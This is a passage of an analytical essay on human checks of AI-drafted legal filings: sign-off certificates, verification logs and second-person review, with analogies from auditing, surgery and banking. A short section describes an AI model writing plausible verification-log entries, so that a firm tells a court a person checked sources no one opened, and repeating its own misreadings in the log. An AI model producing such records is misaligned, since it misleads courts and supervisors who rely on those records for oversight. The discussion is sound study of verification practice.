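US judges disagree about whether a special certificate is necessary. *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, requires anyone who uses generative AI in cases before the chief judge to name the tool and certify that they checked the accuracy of whatever it drafted. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a judge's order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, simply tells people who use AI to follow the existing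 rules, including Rule 11. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that another judge, Fuentes, withdrew an AI order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome, and that the Fifth Circuit appeals court decided not to adopt a proposed rule.

The sceptics argue, with good reason, that a second signature makes nobody more responsible if a lawyer's ordinary signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry. *Johnson v. Dunn* suggests one exception, because a certificate required with every filing would also have covered the discovery motions that Rule 11 leaves out. A separate certificate can also spell out what the check includes, as North Carolina's does, while Rule 11 leaves the signer to work out what is reasonable.

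### Signatures on foreclosures and payments

American mortgage companies relied on unsupported signatures on a far larger scale after the 2008 financial crisis. In many states a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. It supports its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge what the borrower owes. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one a minute over 160 working hours. Newspapers called the practice robo-signing.

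The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators examined 14 mortgage companies and about 2,800 foreclosure files for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). They found that employees had sworn to facts they did not personally know, or had signed without a notary present. The borrowers in these files were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies generally had the documents they needed to foreclose, but some foreclosures should not have gone ahead. A judge could not have identified those cases from the affidavits, because the signatures gave no indication of whether a foreclosure was justified, so the regulators had to check the files themselves.

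Robo-signing also shows how a signature can put responsibility on the wrong person. An employee with 10,000 documents to sign each month has no time to read them, and the manager who set the workload never signs. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. Lorraine Brown, who had run a document company called DocX, was also prosecuted and sentenced to five years in prison. Employees there had signed in other people's names, and the Department of Justice counted more than a million fraudulently signed documents. An organisation that makes one person sign for hundreds of AI outputs a day should likewise expect most of the blame to belong to whoever set that number.

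Auditors face the same difficulty when they test whether a company's controls work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates auditors of listed companies in the US. Its *Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) gives the example of a voucher package, the bundle of papers that supports a payment. A signature approving the package does not necessarily mean that the signer reviewed it carefully, or at all. If the signature is not persuasive enough, the auditor should redo the check, for instance by recalculating the prices and totals.

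The board replaced this standard in 2007, but its successor still ranks repeating a control as better evidence that it works than inspecting documents. The older standard also suggested asking signers what they look for and how many errors they have found. These questions would be easy to add to a sign-off rule for AI output. If a lawyer has signed 100 certificates and never found a fault, the AI model may be excellent, or the lawyer may not be checking.

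### What sign-off is good for

The strongest argument for sign-off is its low cost. If a lawyer takes a minute to read and sign a certificate, the imaginary law firm will spend about 17 hours, or $5,000, a year on its 1,000 briefs. If signing leads lawyers to check just ten briefs they would otherwise have skipped, the firm pays $500 in signing time for each extra brief checked, on top of the $1,000 for the check itself. That is a reasonable price if an unchecked brief can get a lawyer removed from a case.

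Sign-off also makes punishment simpler, because a court does not have to work out who in a team promised to check what. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides + "Rubberstamp[ing]" by "Local Counsel"* reports on local counsel who signed filings that colleagues had drafted. The court removed them from the case and fined them $1,000 each, while the drafters paid $2,500 and $3,500. Some penalties are now much heavier. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four hallucinated cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Her other violations included neglecting clients, so the hallucinated cases explain only part of the suspension.

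This advantage applies mostly to professionals. About 60% of the US cases of improper AI use in court filings involve people without a lawyer, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These people have no licence to lose, and judges may be reluctant to hold a missing certificate against them. Ropes & Gray describe a 2025 case in which plaintiffs without a lawyer had used AI to translate parts of a motion. The government asked the court to strike out the motion because the plaintiffs had not filed North Carolina's AI certificate. The judge refused, saying the certificate existed to protect the court from fictitious citations, not to be used against valid submissions.

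A signature would also help if it made people check more carefully. The classic experiment on accountability and machines is *Accountability and Automation Bias* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong advice. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the events the aid had not reported, and followed its bad advice less often, than those who were not accountable. The aid was a simple warning system, far from today's AI, but people face much the same temptation to let the machine do the checking.

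A newer experiment on AI advice, *Check the Box!* (2023), is less encouraging. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues had people choose job applicants with the help of AI recommendations. Telling one group that the system could make errors led them to verify the recommendations more thoroughly, but reminding another group that the decision was their responsibility did not. A bare sign-off is closer to that reminder than to real accountability, in which people expect somebody to ask about their work. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), supports this reading. It found that accountability improved people's thinking mainly when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain how they reached a decision to an audience whose views they did not know.

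Changing the task may do more than reminding people of their duty. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that interrupt people before they accept an AI's advice, such as making them decide first or wait for the answer. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the AI's reasoning did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, whereas signatures are popular because they don't interrupt anyone.

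A firm that moves the signature line to the top of its review form has no good reason to expect more checking. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people gave more truthful answers when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Part of the evidence came from customers of an insurance company who reported their cars' mileage. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six failed attempts to reproduce the effect, one with 1,235 participants. The next year Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, who run the blog Data Colada, showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. About as many cars had supposedly covered 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had gone beyond 50,000. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021.

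## Verification logs: written proof that sources were opened

A reviewer who keeps a verification log vouches for each citation separately. If Rob Wilder had kept one in *Doe*, he would have had to compare each quotation with the case, leave its line in the log blank or write something false. He could sign the certificate without facing that choice.

How much a log proves depends on what the reviewer has to enter in it. A list of 40 ticks is no better evidence that the sources were opened than a single sign-off, because a reviewer can tick every box without opening any of them.

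### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence in the log | What it shows if genuine | What a reviewer who skipped the check would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked line | The reviewer claims to have checked this citation | Tick the line |
| Link | The source exists | Look up the source and copy the address |
| Printed source | Somebody retrieved the full text | Print it without reading it |
| Access record | An account opened the source at a certain time | Open the source and close it again |
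| Marked passage | Somebody found words that seem to support the claim | Find a plausible passage, or get an AI model to find one |

A genuine link rules out a hallucinated citation, but a reviewer can copy one after the 30-second lookup and skip the other four and a half minutes of the check. The link also has to come from a database, because a chatbot can invent a web address as easily as a case name.

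The origin of a printed copy matters for the same reason, since ChatGPT wrote the copies in *Mata*. Even genuine printouts don't show that anyone read them. If the average judgment is 15 pages long, a brief with 40 citations comes with 600 pages attached, all of which could be unread. The printouts mainly help the next reader, who doesn't have to fetch the sources.

Research systems can automatically keep access records, which a reviewer can't easily edit. They are better at revealing skipped checks than at proving completed ones. A lawyer who claims to have read 40 cases when the database shows they opened none needs a good explanation, such as having used a paper copy or a colleague's login. An access record would have revealed that Matthew Reeves added five citations in *Johnson v. Dunn* without looking any of them up. It would probably not have revealed Wilder's mistake, because he had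 checked his cases but not his quotations.

A passage copied or highlighted beside the claim it supports is the strongest evidence that a reviewer checked the source. A reviewer who hasn't read the case has to find words in it that support the claim, which is much of the work of checking. If the brief contains an invented quotation, the reviewer won't find a matching passage in the case.

Marked passages also make a check quicker to repeat. If comparing a claim with a marked passage takes one minute instead of five, a partner can recheck all 40 citations in 40 minutes rather than three hours and 20 minutes. But a partner who reads only the marked lines is primed by them, and could miss a following paragraph where the court rejects the argument it has just described.

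### A bad entry and a good one

Suppose a brief from the imaginary law firm states that federal courts have held that lawyers may use AI, and cites *Mata v. Avianca*. Two lawyers might log the check like this:

| | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Blank | Federal courts have held that lawyers may use AI |
| Source | *Mata* | *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023), opened in Westlaw |
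| Passage | Blank | Page 448, first paragraph: "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool" |
| Finding | OK | Partly supports the claim. This is one trial court, and the words are an introductory remark rather than a ruling |
| Action | Blank | Changed "federal courts have held" to "one federal court has said" |
| Who and when | JS, 3 Nov | J. Smith, 3 November 2026, 2.10 pm |

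Anyone with access to the case can turn to page 448 and see whether the good entry is correct. The bad entry may record an honest and careful check, but nobody except the person who wrote it can tell.

The finding and the action are the most useful fields in the log. When a lawyer corrects a claim, the change to the brief is evidence of the check, whereas forty entries of "OK" leave no evidence in the brief.

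### Judge Wingate's rule

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, has adopted a rule that relies on printed sources. On 20 July 2025 his court issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. The defendants asked the court to correct it, and the court replaced it three days later. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded an explanation, and Wingate (2025) gave one in a letter of 21 October to the director of the federal courts' administrative office.

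Wingate's chambers already required every draft to go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose results the clerks verified. This draft reached the public docket without any of that review. Under the new rule, a second law clerk must independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before Wingate receives it. His staff also print all the cited cases from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach them to the final draft.

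The printouts suit this failure well because an early draft can look just like a finished opinion, and missing printouts show that it is unfinished. Specifying Westlaw also keeps out copies written by a chatbot. But nobody has to mark the relevant passages, so a clerk could print every case without reading any.

The printing requirement also covers only cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* summarises the faults in Wingate's order and in an opinion from Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey. They included misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case, and fake quotations attributed to defendants. A clerk needs the text of the law and the parties' filings to catch those faults. A log for AI-drafted work should therefore cover factual claims as well as citations.

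A law school intern used ChatGPT for research despite Judge Neals's spoken ban on AI, and an early draft again reached the docket without review. Neals (2025) responded differently, putting the ban in writing and strengthening his multi-level review, but his letter mentions no requirement to attach sources. If somebody breaks the ban again, the reviewers will have no more evidence than before.

Lawyers have received similar advice about keeping evidence. The National Center for State Courts, a US non-profit, publishes a guide to hallucinations with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells Westlaw. *A Legal Practitioner's Guide to AI and Hallucinations* (2026), a notice from the co-author's law firm, Holland & Knight, gives the main rule as "never trust, always verify" and mentions multiple reviews. The centre's web summary tells lawyers to check every citation, case, statute,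 rule and claim, and to match the effort to the risk.

In *What Legal AI Hallucinations Are and How to Stop Them*, Cerasia (2026) advises lawyers to keep proof that they verified each authority, such as a screenshot, a database link or a Westlaw print record, together with a log of who checked what and when. The article appears on the website of Neota Logic, which sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound without the software. The National Center for State Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) says that AI tools should link to their underlying sources so that people can verify them.

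Lawyers without written proof that they opened their sources have to ask a court to take their word for it. In the English case *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases. According to *Week 10*, a set of course slides from the LSE Data Science Institute, she claimed to have a box of photocopied cases and lists of ratios (the legal reasons for decisions), but the judge found this implausible.

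In *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, Rovini (2026) describes a New York appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which a lawyer said he had checked his papers, but five filings cited at least 23 fabricated cases. More than half of these were submitted after the other side had raised the problem. Rovini advises lawyers to pull the original source for every cited case, check the quotations and document the supervisor's sign-off.

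### The auditors' test

Auditors have decades of experience in showing that they did work which investors and regulators rarely see. Their working papers are a kind of verification log. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires these papers to be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the auditors did, found and concluded.

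The US version, *AS 1215* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), applies much the same test. It requires the papers to show clearly that "the work was in fact performed", who did it, who reviewed it and when. Auditors who inspect a sample of documents must identify them, for example by listing the check numbers, so that somebody else could pull the same ones. They need to keep copies or extracts only for significant contracts and agreements.

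The bad *Mata* entry fails this test. An experienced lawyer from another firm could see that JS did something on 3 November, but not whether JS looked up the case, compared a quotation or read the judgment. The good entry passes and is much shorter than a printed judgment, so a firm can meet the auditors' standard without 600 pages of attachments.

Auditors work from a list of planned steps and initial each one when they finish it. As it explained in the reasons it published with *AS 1215* in 2004, the PCAOB decided that these initials should generally not be the only evidence that someone performed a step.

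The board had also proposed a tougher rule, borrowed from California law, under which missing documentation would create a presumption that the auditors had not done the work. They could rebut it, but not by oral explanation alone. Commenters objected that the presumption might be applied in court cases, and that ruling out oral explanations would make it impossible to rebut. The board dropped the presumption, but an auditor with missing documentation still needs persuasive other evidence that the work was done, and an oral explanation can only clarify what is already in writing.

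Others complained that the standard would produce more paperwork without better audits. The board answered that auditors need not record every conversation or provisional conclusion, only the procedures, the evidence and the final conclusions. A law firm could limit its logs in the same way. The log should show where the lawyer found support for a claim, but it doesn't need to list cases the lawyer read and decided not to cite.

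### Logs filled in afterwards

A lawyer who skipped the checks could fill in the log weeks later, when somebody asks to see it. Auditors have done the equivalent. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) told members about an April 2016 PCAOB alert on auditors who improperly altered their papers in connection with an inspection or investigation.

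In September 2021 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 over backdated working papers. Between 2016 and 2018, audit staff had changed the date settings on their computers so that their electronic sign-offs carried earlier dates. Ontario's accounting regulator separately made the firm pay about C$1.6 million in fines and costs. The software took the date of each sign-off from a clock that the staff controlled. The dates in a verification log need to come from a clock that its users can't reset, such as one on a central server.

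Former PCAOB employees helped KPMG's American firm learn which of its audits the regulator was going to inspect, and staff then revised the papers for some of them after issuing the audit reports. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over these revisions and over cheating on training exams. In terms of the earlier inequality, a reviewer who knows which logs somebody will read only has to put effort into faking those.

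The PCAOB's standard limits later changes to the audit file. Auditors must finish all necessary procedures before they release their report. They then have 14 days to assemble the file, down from 45 under the board's earlier rule, according to the Federal Register (2024). After that they may add documents but not delete any, and each addition must carry its date, the preparer's name and the reason for it.

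The log for a court brief should close when the lawyer files, because a later check cannot keep an error out of the brief. A lawyer who then finds a missing entry could still add it, marked as late. This would break the rule openly, which is much easier to forgive than backdating the entry.

### Ticked boxes in operating theatres

Even a log completed on time may be inaccurate. The best evidence comes from surgery, where researchers have observed the work in person and compared it with the record.

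The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals around the world for *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

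A much larger study followed in the Canadian province of Ontario. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The result was compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklists may have had a modest benefit, but not the halving seen in the pilot.

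Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. Some of them may only have been ticking boxes, but Ontario's death rate was also less than half the pilot's to begin with, so its hospitals probably already did many of the things on the list. The pilot had no control group, and its hospitals knew that researchers were watching. Together, the two studies show that near-universal reported use doesn't guarantee the pilot's results, but they don't show why.

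In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues studied box-ticking by observing 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time, but the observers did not see any team carry out all 13 items. On average, teams carried out four.

After the hospital retrained its staff and revised the checklist, observers saw the share of items performed rise from 30% in 2011 to 96% in 2013 (Putnam, Levy and colleagues, *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, 2014). The hospital's own records could not have shown this improvement because they started at 100%.

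A record can still provide some information. At a Dutch university hospital, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) found that the odds of dying for patients with a fully completed checklist were less than half those for patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while patients with a partly completed one did no better than before. Emergencies probably explain part of that gap, because staff have less time for forms and patients are more likely to die. But staff there did leave some items blank, so a completed list was more informative than in Texas.

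A law firm therefore can't judge whether its logs are accurate by counting how many are complete. Somebody has to open the sources and compare them with the entries. The surgical teams mostly ticked boxes, and a person can tick "antibiotic given" without knowing whether anyone gave it. A log of marked passages would be harder to complete without checking the source, though nobody seems to have done a study like the Texas one on such a log.

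### When an AI model writes the log

Until recently, inventing a detailed log was tedious. In the earlier example, faking the evidence for a brief cost a lawyer $800 in time, so a $10,000 penalty was enough to deter it at a 2% chance of discovery. An AI model can now produce 40 varied and plausible entries in minutes. If getting the log takes the lawyer five minutes, faking costs $25 and the penalty needed to deter it rises to $48,750, almost as much as under a bare sign-off.

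A log that only looks detailed has lost most of its value. Entries that someone can check against the source remain more useful, because fabrication is more likely to be discovered. Software can compare a quoted passage with the text of the case in seconds and expose one the model made up.

A verification log won't reveal that a model filled it in if the model has access to a legal database and copies real passages with the right page numbers. Every line could be accurate even though no person opened a case. The brief might not be worse, since a good model may read the fortieth case more carefully than a tired lawyer. But the firm would have told the court that a person checked, and if the same model wrote the brief, it may well repeat its misreadings in the log. Database access records help only if they distinguish a lawyer from an AI agent using the lawyer's account.

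*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, November 2026) proposes a system for recording checks on research results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Its example is OpenAI's release of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October. An AI agent locks the list of claims before any checking starts, so that it can't swap a claim for an easier one. It then sends each claim to several mathematical programs, saves the code, the complete output and the start and end times, and keeps failed attempts on the record.

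The agent must also describe each check in plain words, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only". This is a good habit for any log, because a program can correctly report success on a question slightly different from the one in the paper. Similarly, Wilder correctly found that his cases existed but had not checked the quotation. An entry reading "confirmed that the case exists", unlike one reading "verified", would have shown a supervisor that this check was still missing.

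In a trial run, one claim was that the largest value of a function is 0.37. The true maximum is about 0.368, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings and left the choice to the human. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that the same AI writes the checks, the plain-word translations and the later audit, so it could repeat the same misreading in all three. They suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer. They also haven't measured how often the system catches mistakes or whether it saves time.

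*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a record that the accountant starts before seeing the AI's answer, by writing down an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The system then shows the AI's answer with a source for every claim, and the accountant records where they disagree with it and what other evidence they used. They must deal with every unsupported claim before they can sign. For a figure from a table, the record identifies the page, row, column, period and currency.

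A first estimate made this way is evidence that the accountant did some thinking, unless it came from another chatbot. But people can become attached to a wrong first guess. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that compulsory checks can use up scarce time or become "ceremonial". Their software confirms that the required fields exist and refer to real entries, but it doesn't assess the quality of the explanations. It detects changes to a file using hashes, short codes computed from the file's contents, but these can't show that the original was authentic. No accountants have yet tested whether the method improves their judgement.

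### Opened but not understood

A log can prove that a lawyer opened the right case without showing that they understood it. The Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* points out that the AI may also have left out other important cases. Logs are especially poorly suited to catching these omissions, because they cover only the citations in the brief.

A small test by Huang and colleagues illustrates how finding a source differs from checking it. They searched 1,406 pages of bank reports for the origins of 18 figures. Their software ranked the right page first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. But a page of an annual report may contain dozens of numbers, so somebody still has to confirm that the figure belongs to the right year and line.

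Marked passages narrow this gap, and a written finding narrows it further, because a lawyer who has misread the case will often write down the misreading where a colleague can see it. A supervisor could also pick two entries and ask the lawyer to explain them. A lawyer who had an AI write the log and doesn't know the cases would struggle to get through five minutes of questions. The auditors' standard gives oral explanation a roughly similar role, allowing it to supplement the written record but not replace it.

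### Logs as evidence against their authors

Some lawyers will worry that the other side could obtain the log. White & Case's *Five things you should know about GenAI and litigation* advises lawyers to consider what their prompts, the instructions people type into an AI model, might reveal if disclosed. A candid log could reveal more because it lists the brief's weak points. Auditors have to document information that contradicts their conclusions, but a lawyer who did the same could help the other side write its reply if it obtained the log.

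Logs for court filings carry some risk of disclosure, but US rules generally protect documents that lawyers prepare for litigation, especially those that reveal their opinions about the case. A lawyer accused of filing hallucinated citations may want to produce the log voluntarily, but could then lose some of that protection. It is therefore sensible to keep the log factual. It can record that a passage is a remark and not a ruling, and that the lawyer changed the brief accordingly. Views on whether the argument will succeed belong in a separate memo.

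Consultants and other businesses usually lack this protection, so a client could learn from their logs that someone noticed a fault and ignored it. That risk is a reason to fix the fault, since a firm without a log may find it harder to prove that an honest reviewer did the work. Regulators are also starting to expect records. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, included "appropriate records" in its May 2026 guidance on AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in courts demands disciplined legal workflows*.

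## Four-eyes review: a second person before release

A verification log makes a check easy to repeat, but nobody has to repeat it. Four-eyes review, known in banking as maker-checker, requires a second person to check the output before release.

### How banks split a payment

Suppose a bank has to pay a supplier $80,000. One employee, the maker, enters the account number and the amount. The bank's software holds the payment until a second employee, the checker, compares it with the invoice and releases it. The maker's login can't release payments, and the checker's can't create or change them, so neither can send money alone. The software records both logins.

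The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, gave the reason for such splits in its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). Supervisors investigating major bank losses typically found that one person held conflicting duties and so could take money or hide losses. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore who ran both the trading desk and the office that settled its trades, hid losses of £827 million.

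A checker doesn't have to be very thorough to deter fraud. A dishonest maker has to fool or recruit the checker, and one who expects a third of fake payments to fail has a good reason not to try. Checking doesn't deter an AI model's mistakes. Hallucinated citations appear whether or not anyone is going to look for them, so a checker who finds a third of them lets the rest through.

The separation of roles is still worth copying. A lawyer who has spent a day drafting with a chatbot wants the draft to be finished, and a colleague is more likely to notice its faults. But the checker has to be a second person. If the firm counts the AI as the maker and the lawyer who prompted it as the checker, it formally has a maker-checker system, but only one person looks at the brief.

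The checker's job is harder to copy. A payment has a few fields to compare with an invoice, while a brief with 40 citations takes over three hours to check. Even with payments, honest mistakes get through. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but also sent them roughly $894 million of its own money. A maker, a checker and a more senior approver had all passed the payment. In *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), Judge Jesse Furman found that all three believed that filling in one field of the payment software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, when they needed to fill in three fields. Separate logins help prevent theft, but they could not catch an honest mistake that all three people shared.

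### Approving and re-checking

The Basel Committee lists approvals and verifications as different controls. Approval makes sure a manager knows about a transaction and is accountable for it, while verification tests the details. A rule that a second person must "review" AI output could require either.

William Lunsford approved a motion in *Johnson v. Dunn* after a 15-minute skim. A partner who reads a brief this way can judge whether the argument suits the client but checks none of the citations. Ten more approvals of the same kind would still leave the citations unchecked.

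A second person who goes back to the sources can work in three ways. One is an independent check, in which the firm gives a second lawyer the brief and a database login but not the first lawyer's log. The second lawyer opens all 40 sources and writes down findings before the two compare results. Judge Wingate's rule requires independent review by a second law clerk. An independent check takes about as much work as the first one.

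In a primed check, the second lawyer starts from the log and its marked passages. This is much faster, but the second lawyer is prone to repeat the first lawyer's misreadings.

In a collaborative check, the two sit down together. One reads out the claim, the other finds the passage, and they agree on what it means. This is a good way to settle a hard question or train a junior lawyer. But it produces only one finding per citation, and a junior may go along with a senior colleague's misreading, so a firm should count it as one careful check.

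Banking software offers a quick compromise. Oracle's manuals for Flexcube, the program Citibank was using, describe a setting that makes the checker retype chosen fields, such as the amount, before seeing the rest. A law firm could similarly have the second lawyer spend about 25 minutes reading five of the 40 cases and writing a sentence on what each decided before opening the log. This kind of check wouldn't catch every kind of mistake. Citibank's checker, for example, would probably have retyped the same wrong entries.

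### What two reviewers find together

Let *d* be the first reviewer's detection rate, and *e* the share of the errors missed by the first reviewer that the second one finds. Then

share of errors stopped = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *e*

If two independent reviewers each find 70% of errors, the second finds 70% of the 30% that the first missed. That adds 21 percentage points, so together they find 91%.

This calculation assumes that people work as hard in pairs as they do alone. Social loafing is the drop in individual effort when people share responsibility for a task. Each reviewer hurries because a colleague will check the brief later or already has. If this cuts each reviewer's detection rate to 45%, together they find 45% of the errors plus 45% of the remaining 55%, or just under 70%, which is about what one reviewer finds working alone. If only one reviewer's rate drops, the pair still finds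 about 84%.

Two reviewers also catch fewer errors when they share blind spots. For example, 20 of 100 errors might be invisible to both because both search for the quotation and never read on to the paragraph where the court rejects it. If each reviewer alone would find 70 errors, those are 70 of the 80 visible ones. The first reviewer then leaves ten visible errors and the second finds about nine of them, so the pair stops 79% of errors instead of the 91% it would stop if their misses were independent.

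| | First reviewer finds | Second finds, of the rest | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 70% | – | 70% |
| Two independent reviewers | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Same, but 20% of errors are invisible to both | 70% | 29% | 79% |
| Both loaf | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| Both loaf, and 20% of errors are invisible to both | 45% | 36% | 65% |
| Each checks half the citations | 35% | 54% | 70% |

A pair that loafs and shares a blind spot does worse than one person working properly. The last row is an easy mistake to make. Two lawyers who split the citations save time, and both can truthfully say they reviewed the brief, but only one person has looked at each citation.

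At Citibank, *e* was zero for the error that mattered, and a fourth approver with the same training would have left it at zero. A checker who compared the interest due with the amount about to leave the bank would have had a better chance of catching the error. For briefs, the equivalent is a second reviewer who starts from the cases or the other side's likely objections instead of the first reviewer's notes.

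Independent checks also help a firm estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Suppose two lawyers each find 14 errors in a batch of briefs, and ten of those errors are on both lists. The estimated total is 14 × 14 ÷ 10, or about 20. Together the lawyers have found 18, so perhaps two remain.

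This estimate is too low when both reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose neither lawyer can detect four of the 20 errors, and each finds 14 of the other 16. About 12 of the errors they find will be the same, so the formula gives a total of about 16. Together the lawyers have found 16, so they will conclude that none are left.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion of 9 April 2026 is the best-known case of AI errors getting past a second review, although it is unclear how much of a second review there was. The law firm filed the motion in New York for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, wrote to Chief Bankruptcy Judge Martin Glenn to apologise for hallucinations in it.

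The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the substance of Dietderich's letter. The firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished them. It trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. Dietderich admitted that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the firm's general process for reviewing citations had also failed.

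The letter came with a list of corrections. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* puts the number at roughly 40, and the New York Times counted around three dozen, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. AI did not cause all of the errors, which were spread over the motion, several related filings and some declarations. They included wrong page or volume numbers, quotations that did not appear in the cases, and a few formatting slips in references to human rights reports. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that the filings also misdescribed rulings.

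The errors people made also suggest that reviewers skipped many of the lookups, rather than doing them all and misjudging difficult points. Anyone who looked up a citation with a wrong volume number should have noticed the mistake, whether a person or the AI had typed it.

Press reports, including those by PYMNTS and Mukunda, mention a "secondary" review process, but in the quoted letter Dietderich wrote only of a "review process". He did not tell the court who did the review, whether that person had also worked on the draft, whether anyone opened the sources, or whether the reviewers knew AI had been involved. Joe Patrice of Above the Law takes him to mean the traditional method, in which a junior lawyer prints the cases and checks every line, and a more experienced lawyer then repeats the process.

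Two independent reviewers who each find 70% of errors leave 9% behind. If they left 40, the drafts must have contained about 440, far more than is likely even in a careless set. Either at least one reviewer did not complete the check, or the reviewers were finding much less than 70% of errors.

Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented companies opposing the motion, found the errors and alerted Sullivan & Cromwell. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that earlier in the year Boies Schiller lawyers had failed to catch hallucinated content in a filing against Amazon, which a lawyer at another firm on their own side had produced with AI. Two incidents prove very little, but it would be natural for people to read an ally's draft hoping that it is finished and an opponent's hoping to find errors. A firm could therefore try telling the second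 reviewer to attack the brief as the other side would.

Checking can't be left to opposing lawyers, who don't always do it. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations*, in the *ABA Journal*, describes a New York appeal, *Landberg v. City of New York*, in which a judge criticised a lawyer for failing to tell the court about the false citations in the other side's brief.

Sullivan & Cromwell seems to have escaped a penalty. Glenn approved the corrected motion on 23 April in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, which doesn't mention the errors. The firm still represented the liquidators in June, when the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for them in *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings*. Law360's list of its coverage of the case, *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026), runs to 22 June and includes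 no sanction. Dietderich told the judge that the firm had started a full review of how the errors happened. It had also rechecked all its filings in the case and found more clerical mistakes, but none that it blamed on AI.

A second reviewer also needs enough time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a brief in Delaware that cited authorities invented by AI. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. If each citation takes five minutes to check, a colleague who gets a 40-citation brief an hour before the deadline can check only 12. A four-eyes rule should therefore set a time by which the second person must have the draft, or reviewers will approve drafts they have barely checked.

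### Two people for every face match

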